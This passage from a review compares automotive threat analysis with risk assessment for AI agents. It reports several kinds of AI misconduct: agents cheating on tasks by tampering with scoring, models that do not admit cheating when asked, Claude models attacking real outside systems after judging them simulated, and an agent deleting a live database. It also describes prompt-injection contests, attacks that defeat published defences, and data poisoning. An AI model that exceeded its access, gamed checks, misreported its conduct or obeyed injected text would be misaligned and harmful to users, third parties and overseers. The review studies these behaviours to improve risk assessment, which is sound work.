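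The success rates come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues compiled, with 44 records covering 37 language model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. The 64% in the example is the published rate for one attack on a small Llama 3 model. It is weak evidence of how often the same attack would succeed on another model, especially one with different tools and safeguards.

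ATAG also treats some safeguards as all or nothing. In the trip planner, the attack can begin only if the first agent lacks input filtering. Adding a filter removes the attack path from the graph, even if the filter stops only half of all attempts. The two case studies don't test whether ATAG can discover unknown attacks, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules to represent attacks they had already designed.

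### Judgement and measurement

Experts still produce most risk ratings for agents. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) assessed ten threats to an agent that monitors a computer network. They scored each threat from 1 to 3 on likelihood, on impact and on exploitability, then multiplied the three scores. Overloading the agent received the maximum of 27. Likelihood and exploitability overlap, so an easy attack can gain points twice for the same reason.

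They then flooded the agent with traffic, which slowed its dashboard updates. The interval between updates grew about 13-fold according to one passage, while another gives a delay of up to 13 seconds. The test shows that an overload can happen, but not whether its likelihood should score 3 rather than 2.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues collected much more data in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025). The researchers, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, attacked NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes a report. Their method, Agent Red Teaming via Probes (ARP), inserts an attack at a chosen point in the system and measures the effect at later points.

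The researchers defined 22 threat scenarios, such as a document that makes the assistant add a phishing link to its report. They prepared 21 attacks for each scenario and ran each attack five times because the model's responses vary, which gave 2,310 runs. They scored each run from 0 to 1 at three stages: the first summary, the revision and the final report.

At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. For attacks hidden in outside material, the average score fell from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. When the user made the harmful request directly, it rose from 0.42 to 0.44. The later stages therefore gave some protection against attacks in outside material but none against harmful requests from the user. Ghosh and colleagues say the two later stages reduced the risk from outside material by 68% and 65%, but the scores match these figures only if they are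 the shares of risk that remained after each stage (0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17).

The researchers also tested a safeguard by instructing the final stage not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. They repeated the scenarios in which the assistant had most readily included such material. The average score fell by about half, but in every scenario at least one attack still succeeded completely.

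An analyst turning these results into a likelihood rating must decide which number to use. The average includes both good and bad attacks, so it would fall if the researchers added more bad ones. A real attacker would look for the best attack and reuse it. By that reasoning, the safeguard achieved much less than the average suggests, and the best attack's success rate over many repetitions would be more informative. Five runs per attack give only a rough estimate of that rate.

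The measurements also leave out things that a TARA needs. Ghosh and colleagues inserted the hidden text after the search had finished, so they didn't measure how often the assistant would find an attacker's document. Skilled people wrote the initial attacks and Lakera's attack software produced variants, but the scores don't reflect how much time or expertise this took. Attack potential, by contrast, rates effort but not how often the finished attack works.

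The scoring was also imperfect. A language model judged many of the results, and in a sample of 99, its score matched a human's exactly 76.8% of the time and was within half a point 98% of the time. The assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps and can only search, so the study didn't test accidents or the misuse of more powerful tools. The results can't support a rating for an agent like OpenClaw, which chooses its own tools and can change a database.

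### How far published experiments can help

Analysts who can't run thousands of tests might use published ones. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed 66 studies and selected 22 that had carried out attacks on agents and released at least some of their code, attack texts or data. These materials let others inspect the work, but Baek and colleagues point out that they don't prove anyone can reproduce the results. For example, a repeat may depend on a commercial model that has since changed.

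Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents, and only seven tested a defence. They therefore provide little evidence for estimating the residual risk of a system with several agents. Baek and colleagues selected only studies with public materials, so other evidence may exist.

The published success rates also measure different things. In one study, an attack succeeds when the model writes forbidden text; in another, when the agent selects a malicious tool; and in a third, when the agent completes a harmful action. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether an attack changed the model's response, the agent's plan or action, or the outside world. Changes to the outside world matter most for a damage scenario. Without separate reporting, a method like ATAG, which multiplies rates from several sources, could combine rates that measure different outcomes.

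### Comparison with the automotive workflow

| | Automotive TARA | MATRA | ATAG | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assets** | Objects whose compromise can harm road users | Data, accounts and other resources that matter to the business | No separate asset list; describes agents, tools and connections | No separate asset list; each scenario has an attacker's goal |
| **Paths** | Attack paths, often from attack trees | Attack trees | Graph generated from facts and rules | Effects of an attack traced through the system |
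| **Ratings** | Four levels each for impact and feasibility, risk from 1 to 5 | Three levels each for impact and likelihood, risk from 1 to 9 | Risks multiplied along each path | Success from 0 to 1 |
| **Accidents** | Left to functional safety | Rated alongside attacks | Not covered | Not tested |
| **Evidence** | Mostly expert judgement | Expert judgement | Success rates from papers and the researchers' own attacks | 2,310 runs on one assistant |

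Several supposed advantages of the automotive workflow are common to good risk methods in general. Without relying on the car industry's standard, Van hamme and colleagues and Nagaraja and Bahsi also separate the harm from the difficulty of the attack, follow whole paths instead of rating isolated threats, and let engineers trace a control back to the harm it should prevent. The standard's shared vocabulary is useful to carmakers and their suppliers, but security staff at a company that builds email assistants may already know CVSS or SP 800-30.

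The automotive workflow rates effort in more detail than MATRA, which compares only the attacker's skill with the skill required. The extra factors in attack potential are useful if they distinguish one attack from another, but they mostly did not for the undefended Gemini assistants. The published OpenClaw assessment also has no equivalent of the cybersecurity claim, the automotive record of why a risk is acceptable.

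The clearest difference is that a TARA puts road users first, whereas MATRA rates harm to the business. In the OpenClaw case, the theft of customers' data is rated high-impact because of its regulatory consequences for the developer. A leak that ruined one customer's life but cost the company little could be rated low. HEAVENS had a similar bias towards the manufacturer until Lautenbach and colleagues revised it. Analysts could correct MATRA's bias by asking the same impact questions from the customers' point of view.

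## Where does the workflow break down for learned components?

An analyst assessing an agent has to estimate how a language model will respond to what it reads, because no specification defines this. This causes problems at several points in a TARA. Some have workable remedies, but others affect the ratings themselves.

### Varying responses to the same input

Stappen and colleagues object that engineers developed TARA for deterministic systems with well-defined interfaces. In such a system, a forged message that switches off a headlamp once will do so again under the same conditions, so an analyst can learn a lot from one test. According to Eslami and Yu, the automotive standards focus on hardware interfaces, in-vehicle networks, diagnostic ports and mobile connections, and provide no way to analyse failures that come from an agent's reasoning or long-term memory.

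Agent interfaces can look well defined but restrict very little. In Google's A2A protocol, a message has separate fields for text, files and structured data, but Stappen and colleagues point out that the text field accepts any string, the file field any content or web address, and the data field any set of labelled values. They suspect this tidy format can make matters worse, because developers may skip checks they would apply to free text from a user.

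The variation between runs is measurable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 metrics of an agent's reliability, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Four of the metrics measure how much an agent varies between runs of the same task. One of these four, outcome consistency, uses the share of runs, p, in which an agent succeeds at a task:

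Consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all ten runs scores 1, one that succeeds in nine scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in five scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric measures how repeatable the behaviour is, not how good it is. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen much more.

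Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order each time. This matters for attack path analysis because an analyst who watches an agent read an email and then call the calendar tool has seen one possible run, and the next may include a different tool. They deliberately left attacks out of their tests, so their results show that agents vary in ordinary use but not how much an attacker could gain from that variation.

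Analysts can carry out a TARA without predicting which path the model will take. They can include every tool that the scaffolding permits, just as they include every ECU that a compromised radio could reach. This makes the list of paths longer, and some of them may be very unlikely, but the list doesn't depend on how the model tends to behave. Developers can also put a deterministic component after the learned one, such as Eslami and Yu's rule-based safety check. This works best where engineers can write down what a safe action is, as they easily can with limits on acceleration. A rule that recognises an inappropriate email is harder to write.

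The varying behaviour is manageable when analysts identify assets and paths, but it causes more difficulty when they rate those paths.

### Cheap attempts and repeated attempts

Attack feasibility rates effort and not how often the finished attack works, and for prompt injection that success rate differs widely between models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 simulated situations. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack normally had to cause a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one situation, the attack had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent emails mark a message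 about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Every model failed at least some of the time. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need eight attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, the attacker would need 139. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and some situations are harder than others, but the formula shows how quickly a small chance grows with repeated attempts.

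Annex G's attack-potential approach can account for repeated attempts to some extent, because its elapsed time includes carrying out the attack. But an attacker could send 139 messages in an afternoon. Both attackers would finish within a day and get 0 points for elapsed time, so the feasibility rating would not reflect the 17-fold difference between the two models.

Participants in the contest could try an attack several times and watch the result before submitting it for formal judgement. They submitted about 67,600 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts, including those never submitted. Participants could also see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often they succeed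 in real life. However, the requirement to hide the attack lowers the measured success rate, because it excludes attacks that did harm but left a trace.

One reply is to rate the chance of success separately, as MATRA does with its "residual success" rating. Another is that attackers can't always retry freely. A developer who notices 100 similar messages can block the sender, and a limit on incoming messages means that an attack with a low success rate takes more time. Analysts can count these obstacles in their ratings only if the system has such a limit or somebody is watching the messages.

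### An attempt to measure effort

Attack potential relies on experts to judge effort. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure it instead. RMF stands for "risk measurement framework", and its co-author Jakub Breier is also one of the two authors of *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026). The framework follows ISO/IEC 27004, a standard for measuring how well an organisation's information security performs. It was meant to show how much damage an attack on a neural network can do and how little effort that damage requires. (A neural network is the kind of learned component that recognises objects in camera images. Language models are neural networks too.)

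Schröder and Breier tested it on a small network that classifies German road signs and has no protection against attacks. They used data poisoning, in which someone alters the examples that a network learns from. When they altered half of the training images, accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. They warn that in an autonomous car, such an attack could make the network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

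The framework produced four values:

| Value | Result |
|---|---|
| Extent of damage | 4.62 |
| Attack steps | 21 |
| Attack time | 1,037 seconds |
| Computing resources | 9% of the processor and about 8.1 GB of graphics memory |

The last three all describe effort but have no common unit. Schröder and Breier concluded that they could not combine them into a single effort value, and that readers must interpret all four values individually. They also had no measurements of other attacks, so nobody could tell whether 21 steps is a lot. Even so, they classified the risk as critical because they judged the damage high and the effort low.

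The damage figure of 4.62 appears to be wrong. Schröder and Breier describe it as the sum of four performance measures after the attack, each subtracted from 1. Under that description it can't exceed 4, and the values they publish give 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion about effort.

The effort measurements also omit the access an attacker needs. Training and the attack took about 17 minutes of computer time, but the attacker first had to gain access to half of the training images. A TARA would account for that access under the window of opportunity. The step count has a similar weakness because it counts every sub-goal equally, whether it takes a minute or a month.

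Annex G avoids the problem of units by converting every factor into points, but someone still has to choose how many points a month of work is worth relative to a piece of equipment. Schröder and Breier's result comes from one attack on one unprotected network, so it doesn't prove that a sound common scale is impossible. They expected comparisons to become possible once researchers had measured more attacks in the same way.

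### What imperfect defences do to a residual rating

When analysts calculate residual risk, they assume that a protective measure makes an attack harder. The evidence from 2026 supports this assumption for prompt injection but gives no reason to think the remaining chance of a successful attack is close to zero.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on models from several companies, so an attacker could reuse them. One of the 13 models, SecAlign-70B, was also vulnerable, although Meta had trained it specifically to resist prompt injection.

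Attacks still succeed against more recent models. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Gray Swan's contests cover attempts to talk models out of their safeguards as well as prompt injections.

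A low failure rate can still lead to many victims if an attacker targets enough people. If an attacker sends one message each to 1,000 people whose assistants fail 0.5% of the time, the attack will succeed five times on average. A rating of "unlikely" may therefore be fair for one message to one user but not for a campaign. A residual rating that doesn't specify which of these it covers is ambiguous, even if the failure rate was measured well.

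The contest also casts doubt on Nassi and colleagues' assumption that getting past the defences would take months, expertise in AI and a cluster of processors. Participants had varying levels of experience and attacked the models through a web page for a few weeks. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so expertise did matter. The contest tested models in simulated settings and did not test the five mitigations that Nassi and colleagues recommended, which might have stopped many of the attacks.

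A defence's perfect result against old attacks offers little reassurance that it will stop new ones. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others, who adapted their attacks to particular defences and got past several that had reported a 0% attack success rate.

The strongest reply is to base the residual rating on something other than the model's resistance. If an assistant has no tool for opening windows, an injection can't make it open one, whatever the injection's success rate. If the tool exists but requires a confirmation, the analyst can rate how easily the attacker could obtain it. Because the attacks had to leave no trace in the final reply, users can't be relied on to notice them afterwards. Filters and trained resistance still help, but an analyst has better grounds for a low rating when a restriction outside the model also limits the attacker.

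### Harm with no attacker

A threat scenario normally requires someone who intends harm, but agents can cause damage without such a person. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. MATRA describes a similar hypothetical case in which an agent mistakenly cancels paid bookings.

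Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given the most detailed account of real cases. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests, leaving the internet reachable. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

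The incidents differed considerably:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public collection. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
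- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had interpreted evidence selectively, in favour of the view that their surroundings were simulated, and had kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that any of the models had pursued their own goals or tried to hide their actions.

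The researchers also reran the models from points in the original records, sometimes with altered information. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after they added hints that nobody had authorised the attacks. The internal model had stopped in the original run but carried on in most of the reruns. It may therefore have stopped by luck the first time, so a single record of an agent stopping is weak evidence for a low rating.

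A conventional TARA could have helped with some of this, because engineers would normally write the claim that the test network had no internet connection into the item definition as an assumption, and someone could have checked it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the tests as intended. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

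The correct ratings for the test network would have been hard to find by asking what an attacker might do, because the danger came from the agent inside the system and the organisations harmed were outside it. An analyst would have had to consider that the agent itself might misuse its tools. Monitoring by another model was also an incomplete safeguard. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

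Rabanser and colleagues rate accidents by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are. They keep this score out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the most severe consequences, would still score 0.99 out of 1 for safety.

### The same architecture with a different model

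Developers can replace an agent's language model without changing its tools, memory or connections. The data flow diagram, assets and attack paths stay the same, but the agent's behaviour may be completely different.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

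OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same developer can also differ, and Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model with a 4% rate might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and never in the others. An analyst whose agent resembles that one scenario would need to know which pattern applies.

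Anthropic found a similar difference when it simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems.

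The UK's AI Security Institute gave several models 475 runs each on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and the newer GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%, a difference of about six runs that could easily be chance. The Decoder reports that the institute attributes cheating largely to how a developer trained a model, and not only to how capable the model is. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a safer replacement.

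Asking the agent about its behaviour doesn't solve the problem. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that models did not consistently admit to trying to cheat when asked, and described cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Replacing a model doesn't invalidate the whole TARA. The impact ratings still hold, because the harm from a leaked inbox is the same whichever model leaks it. Analysts need to revisit the ratings that depend on the model's behaviour. A low rate on Gray Swan's cheating test isn't enough to set all of those ratings, because the test doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection.

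### How the car industry divides the problem

Carmakers already use learned components to recognise objects in camera images, and they don't expect ISO/SAE 21434 to cover everything that can go wrong with them. If a car fails to recognise a stop sign because a camera cable has broken, the problem falls under functional safety and ISO 26262, but if the cause is a sticker that somebody put on the sign to mislead the car, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434.

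But the sign might simply be half covered with snow. The camera system can't handle this, even though nothing is broken and nobody has attacked the car. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of the AI component itself, including whether its training prepared it for unusual signs. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

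An agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong records is more like the snow-covered sign than the broken cable. The four Claude incidents are harder to classify because they combined a fault, the misconfigured network, with models that behaved dangerously in a situation their developers hadn't tested.

In February 2021, before ISO/SAE 21434 appeared, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*. They advised carmakers to check the security of AI models and their data systematically throughout the life of the system. They also recommended that AI security policies cover suppliers, and that companies prepare for incidents involving AI components and learn from them. This approach suits changing models better than a single assessment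 during design.

### What the standards still leave out

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, reviewed nine standards and other rules, including the EU's AI Act. They looked for coverage of five weaknesses of neural networks:

- poor generalisation, meaning failure in situations unlike the training data
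- high demand for computing power, which can delay a decision
- lack of explainability, which makes errors hard to trace
- implausible results, such as a pedestrian floating in the air
- lack of robustness against small changes in the input, including deliberate ones

They conclude that the documents together don't fully cover these weaknesses. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't explicitly mention deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness tests. ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, names non-deterministic behaviour and deliberate attacks on learned components, and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. Implausible results have received less attention in risk analysis than poor robustness has.

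The larger gap is between the documents, because safety and security teams work separately even though one weakness can both cause an accident and give an attacker an opening. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore propose a combined procedure in which both teams start from the same item definition. The safety team then does a hazard analysis under ISO 26262 while the security team does a TARA, and they compare their findings for each weakness. In their example of a camera system for a highly automated car, implausible results from the system were a fairly minor safety problem but a more serious security problem, because an attacker could place misleading objects in front of the car.

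The example also shows how easily the two analyses get mixed up. The TARA rates the feasibility of an unfamiliar object on the road as medium because such objects are rare. Rarity makes an accident less likely, but an attacker can put the object there on purpose. Pavlitska and colleagues also exclude the training process from the relevant assets, arguing that the five weaknesses don't directly affect it, but later give a high risk rating to an attack that adds manipulated images to the training data. An analyst who followed the asset list strictly could have missed that attack.

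They acknowledge that the risk levels are their own judgement and that neither incident data nor other experts have confirmed them. Their analysis covers only cameras, so it is somewhat hard to apply to agents. A misleading sticker exploits a pattern that a human driver would ignore, and engineers can describe the network's reaction as a perception error. When an email contains a hidden instruction, the model correctly reads an ordinary sentence but mistakenly treats it as a command. None of the five weaknesses describes that mistake very well.

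## Who checks the assessment, and how is it kept current?

Unlike Pavlitska and colleagues, carmakers have to convince someone else that their ratings are right. In many countries they need type approval, which is official permission to sell a vehicle model, and the authority that grants it examines their risk assessment.

### What the UN regulation requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the conditions in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). The car security company VicOne says on its page *UN R155 compliance* that the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

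The manufacturer must first show that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning processes for finding and treating risks, testing the results, and responding to attacks. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protection. The assessment must cover the vehicle's parts, how they interact, and their connections to outside systems.

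The authority checks the documents and also tests a vehicle, or has a technical service do so. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped the risk assessment, ignored any threat listed in Annex 5, left out proportionate protection or tested too little. The regulation doesn't prescribe ISO/SAE 21434, which it mentions only in a footnote on what the authority's staff should know. But Grimm and colleagues cite UNECE guidance that describes following the standard as a good way to comply with at least part of the regulation.

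Annex 5 sorts its threats into seven groups, beginning with threats to the servers that support vehicles on the road. A manufacturer therefore has to consider attacks like those on Kia and Subaru, even though servers are outside the scope of ISO/SAE 21434. The annex also covers devices plugged into the diagnostic port and owners tricked into enabling an attack. It has no entry for prompt injection, the main weakness of an in-car assistant. The closest is probably "accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source", which appears among threats to the vehicle's communication channels. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so the assistant isn't exempt, but a manufacturer relying on the list could overlook prompt injection.

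The official tests focus mainly on the risks that the manufacturer rated high, so if a TARA underrates an attack, the authority is also less likely to test it. In Breier and Hou's gateway example, a tester who relied on the simpler feasibility approaches would have had little reason to try the open debug port.

After the sale, manufacturers must keep the risk assessment current, monitor vehicles on the road, and check whether their protective measures still work against new threats. They must report to the authority at least once a year. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the company's certificate, and the company can then lose its type approvals. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe" but doesn't specify a number of days.

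It is less clear who would enforce this for an old model. The regulation's post-production phase lasts until no vehicle of the type is in use. But a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs requests guidance from UN regulators on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and on which authority they concern. It gives Regulation No. 155 as one example.

Suppliers can't hold an approval under the regulation. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that carmakers have to identify the risks suppliers introduce and pass security requirements on to those suppliers.

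### What binds agent developers

The rules for agent developers are looser, and many are not yet in force. Under the EU AI Act, cybersecurity duties depend largely on what a system is for. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance, for example with manipulated training data or misleading inputs. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that summarises a user's inbox normally would not.

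In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national systems for checking compliance. It also states that functions meant solely for user assistance or convenience are not safety functions. A voice assistant that only helps the driver would therefore not count as high-risk for performing a safety function, although Stappen and colleagues describe how such an assistant could dangerously distract someone.

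Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models. These duties concern the model, whereas a TARA of an agent would also have to cover its tools, memory and connections.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the car regulation. It applies to hardware and software products that connect to another device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks, document the assessment and update it as appropriate while they support the product. An assistant installed on a phone is more clearly a product than one used only through a website.

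Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the duty also covers products already on the market and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. These reports could give analysts better evidence of which attacks actually happen, but it is unclear how well they will capture prompt injection. Microsoft registered EchoLeak as a vulnerability and fixed it. However, the deadline for the final report is counted from the date of a fix, and David C doubts that prompt injection in general will ever have a complete one.

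SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. They agreed on deadlines in December. The table lists the main dates still ahead, taken from SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

| Date | What is due | Source of the duty |
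|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal safety team, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical safety controls | White House accord (voluntary) |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls; companies also aim to hold a board committee review | White House accord (voluntary) |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems | AI Act |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties, including checks that new products comply | Cyber Resilience Act |
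| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems embedded in products | AI Act |

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Unexpected access of this kind describes the four Claude incidents quite well. But the published commitments don't name a method for rating risks, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor under the accord works for the company it audits and has no power comparable to a type-approval authority's power to stop a carmaker from selling a vehicle. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time of the signing that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

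### Keeping the ratings current

A TARA that was sound when approved can soon become wrong. In Breier and Hou's electromagnetic example, publishing the method can raise the risk of a major harm from 1 to 4 without any change to the car.

The regulation requires a process for keeping the assessment current, but ISO/SAE 21434 gives little guidance on how to do this. Grimm and colleagues found only a side note that allows engineers to update threat scenarios when they evaluate new security information. The standard doesn't specify when to revise the other parts of a TARA or what information engineers need to revise them.

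The proposed "TARA management process" would continue throughout a vehicle's life and connect a company's projects. Its managers would track how the analyses of the vehicle, its components and their sub-components relate, and decide who may see which parts. When someone discovers a weakness, engineers check whether it belongs to a known attack path. If it does, they revise the feasibility rating and the risk. If it doesn't, a threat was missing from the original analysis, which is more worrying because others may be missing too.

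Engineers make a similar check after an incident. If an attack causes harm that matches a known damage scenario, they reconsider that scenario's impact rating. Otherwise, they add a damage scenario and possibly a new threat scenario. However, ISO/SAE 21434 lets engineers start incident handling only as part of vulnerability handling. A carmaker may well notice an attack before it understands the weakness, and Grimm and colleagues argue that it should then stop the attack first.

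A TARA may also fail to produce the evidence needed to update it. Engineers derive requirements from threats, and there may be no particular threat that calls for logs or monitoring. Grimm and colleagues warn that companies can overlook such requirements, even though the regulation requires the ability to detect and investigate attacks.

Keeping the assessment current is harder when parts come from suppliers. A flaw in one chip may affect ECUs from several companies that each rate attack feasibility on their own scale, so the carmaker could receive new ratings that it can't compare. Grimm and colleagues recommend that cybersecurity contracts with suppliers cover the long period after development, when a supplier's engineers may have moved on to other products.

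An agent's assessment can become outdated even faster, because its developer may replace the language model several times a year. Carmakers must notify the authority of any change to a vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance, and the authority then decides whether the approval still holds or another assessment is needed. A similar rule for agents would presumably apply to every change of model, and a manual assessment could hardly be repeated that often.

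### Automating the work

Car security teams already have a similar problem. *Cybersecurity requirements identification using LLMs*, a master's thesis from Chalmers, reports that they spend much of their time updating TARAs because the number of known vulnerabilities keeps rising. Several groups have therefore tried to automate the work with language models.

In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe DefenseWeaver, which generates attack trees and rates them. The user describes the system's hardware, software versions and connections, and supplies a threat scenario with one or more entry points and a target. The description uses an extended version of openXSAM, the exchange format that Bühl is helping to standardise. A search program finds every route from an entry point to the target that visits no component twice.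 It then splits the routes into pieces, each containing one component and its direct connections, because irrelevant detail can make a language model's answers worse.

The language model has three roles. The first is to suggest ways to attack each piece. The second is to join the suggestions into a tree and request changes where the steps don't fit together. The third is to score every step on the five attack-potential factors, rate the impact and determine the risk value. DefenseWeaver rates a path by its hardest step and a scenario by its easiest path.

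Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on attack trees written by experts. The model generates ratings using similar past cases, initially from a set of 116 expert-reviewed threat scenarios. Companies add their own assessments after they pass an outside audit. Reusing past cases should make ratings more consistent, but it can also spread old mistakes or ratings that a newly published attack has made outdated.

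The researchers tested DefenseWeaver on components from four cars: two body-control units, a cockpit controller and a keyless entry system. Testers confirmed 11 attack paths, which the companies have since fixed. The attacks on the two body-control units took the same route, from the entertainment system through a gateway to the unit that controls the doors. But the gateways had different software and interfaces, which an analysis of the network layout alone would have missed. The attacks therefore differed too, and the confirmed paths had a risk of 3 in one car and 4 in the other.

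Yang and colleagues don't report how many suggested paths failed in testing. They also tested only paths with at least medium feasibility, so the results can't show whether DefenseWeaver wrongly rated some easy attacks as difficult.

Seven security experts then drew their own attack trees for six systems, the four car components plus a drone and a ship's electronic chart system, for comparison with DefenseWeaver's. They later scored one another's trees and DefenseWeaver's from 1 to 4, without knowing that a language model was involved.

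| | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Absence of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Average time | 0.43 minutes | 36.12 minutes |

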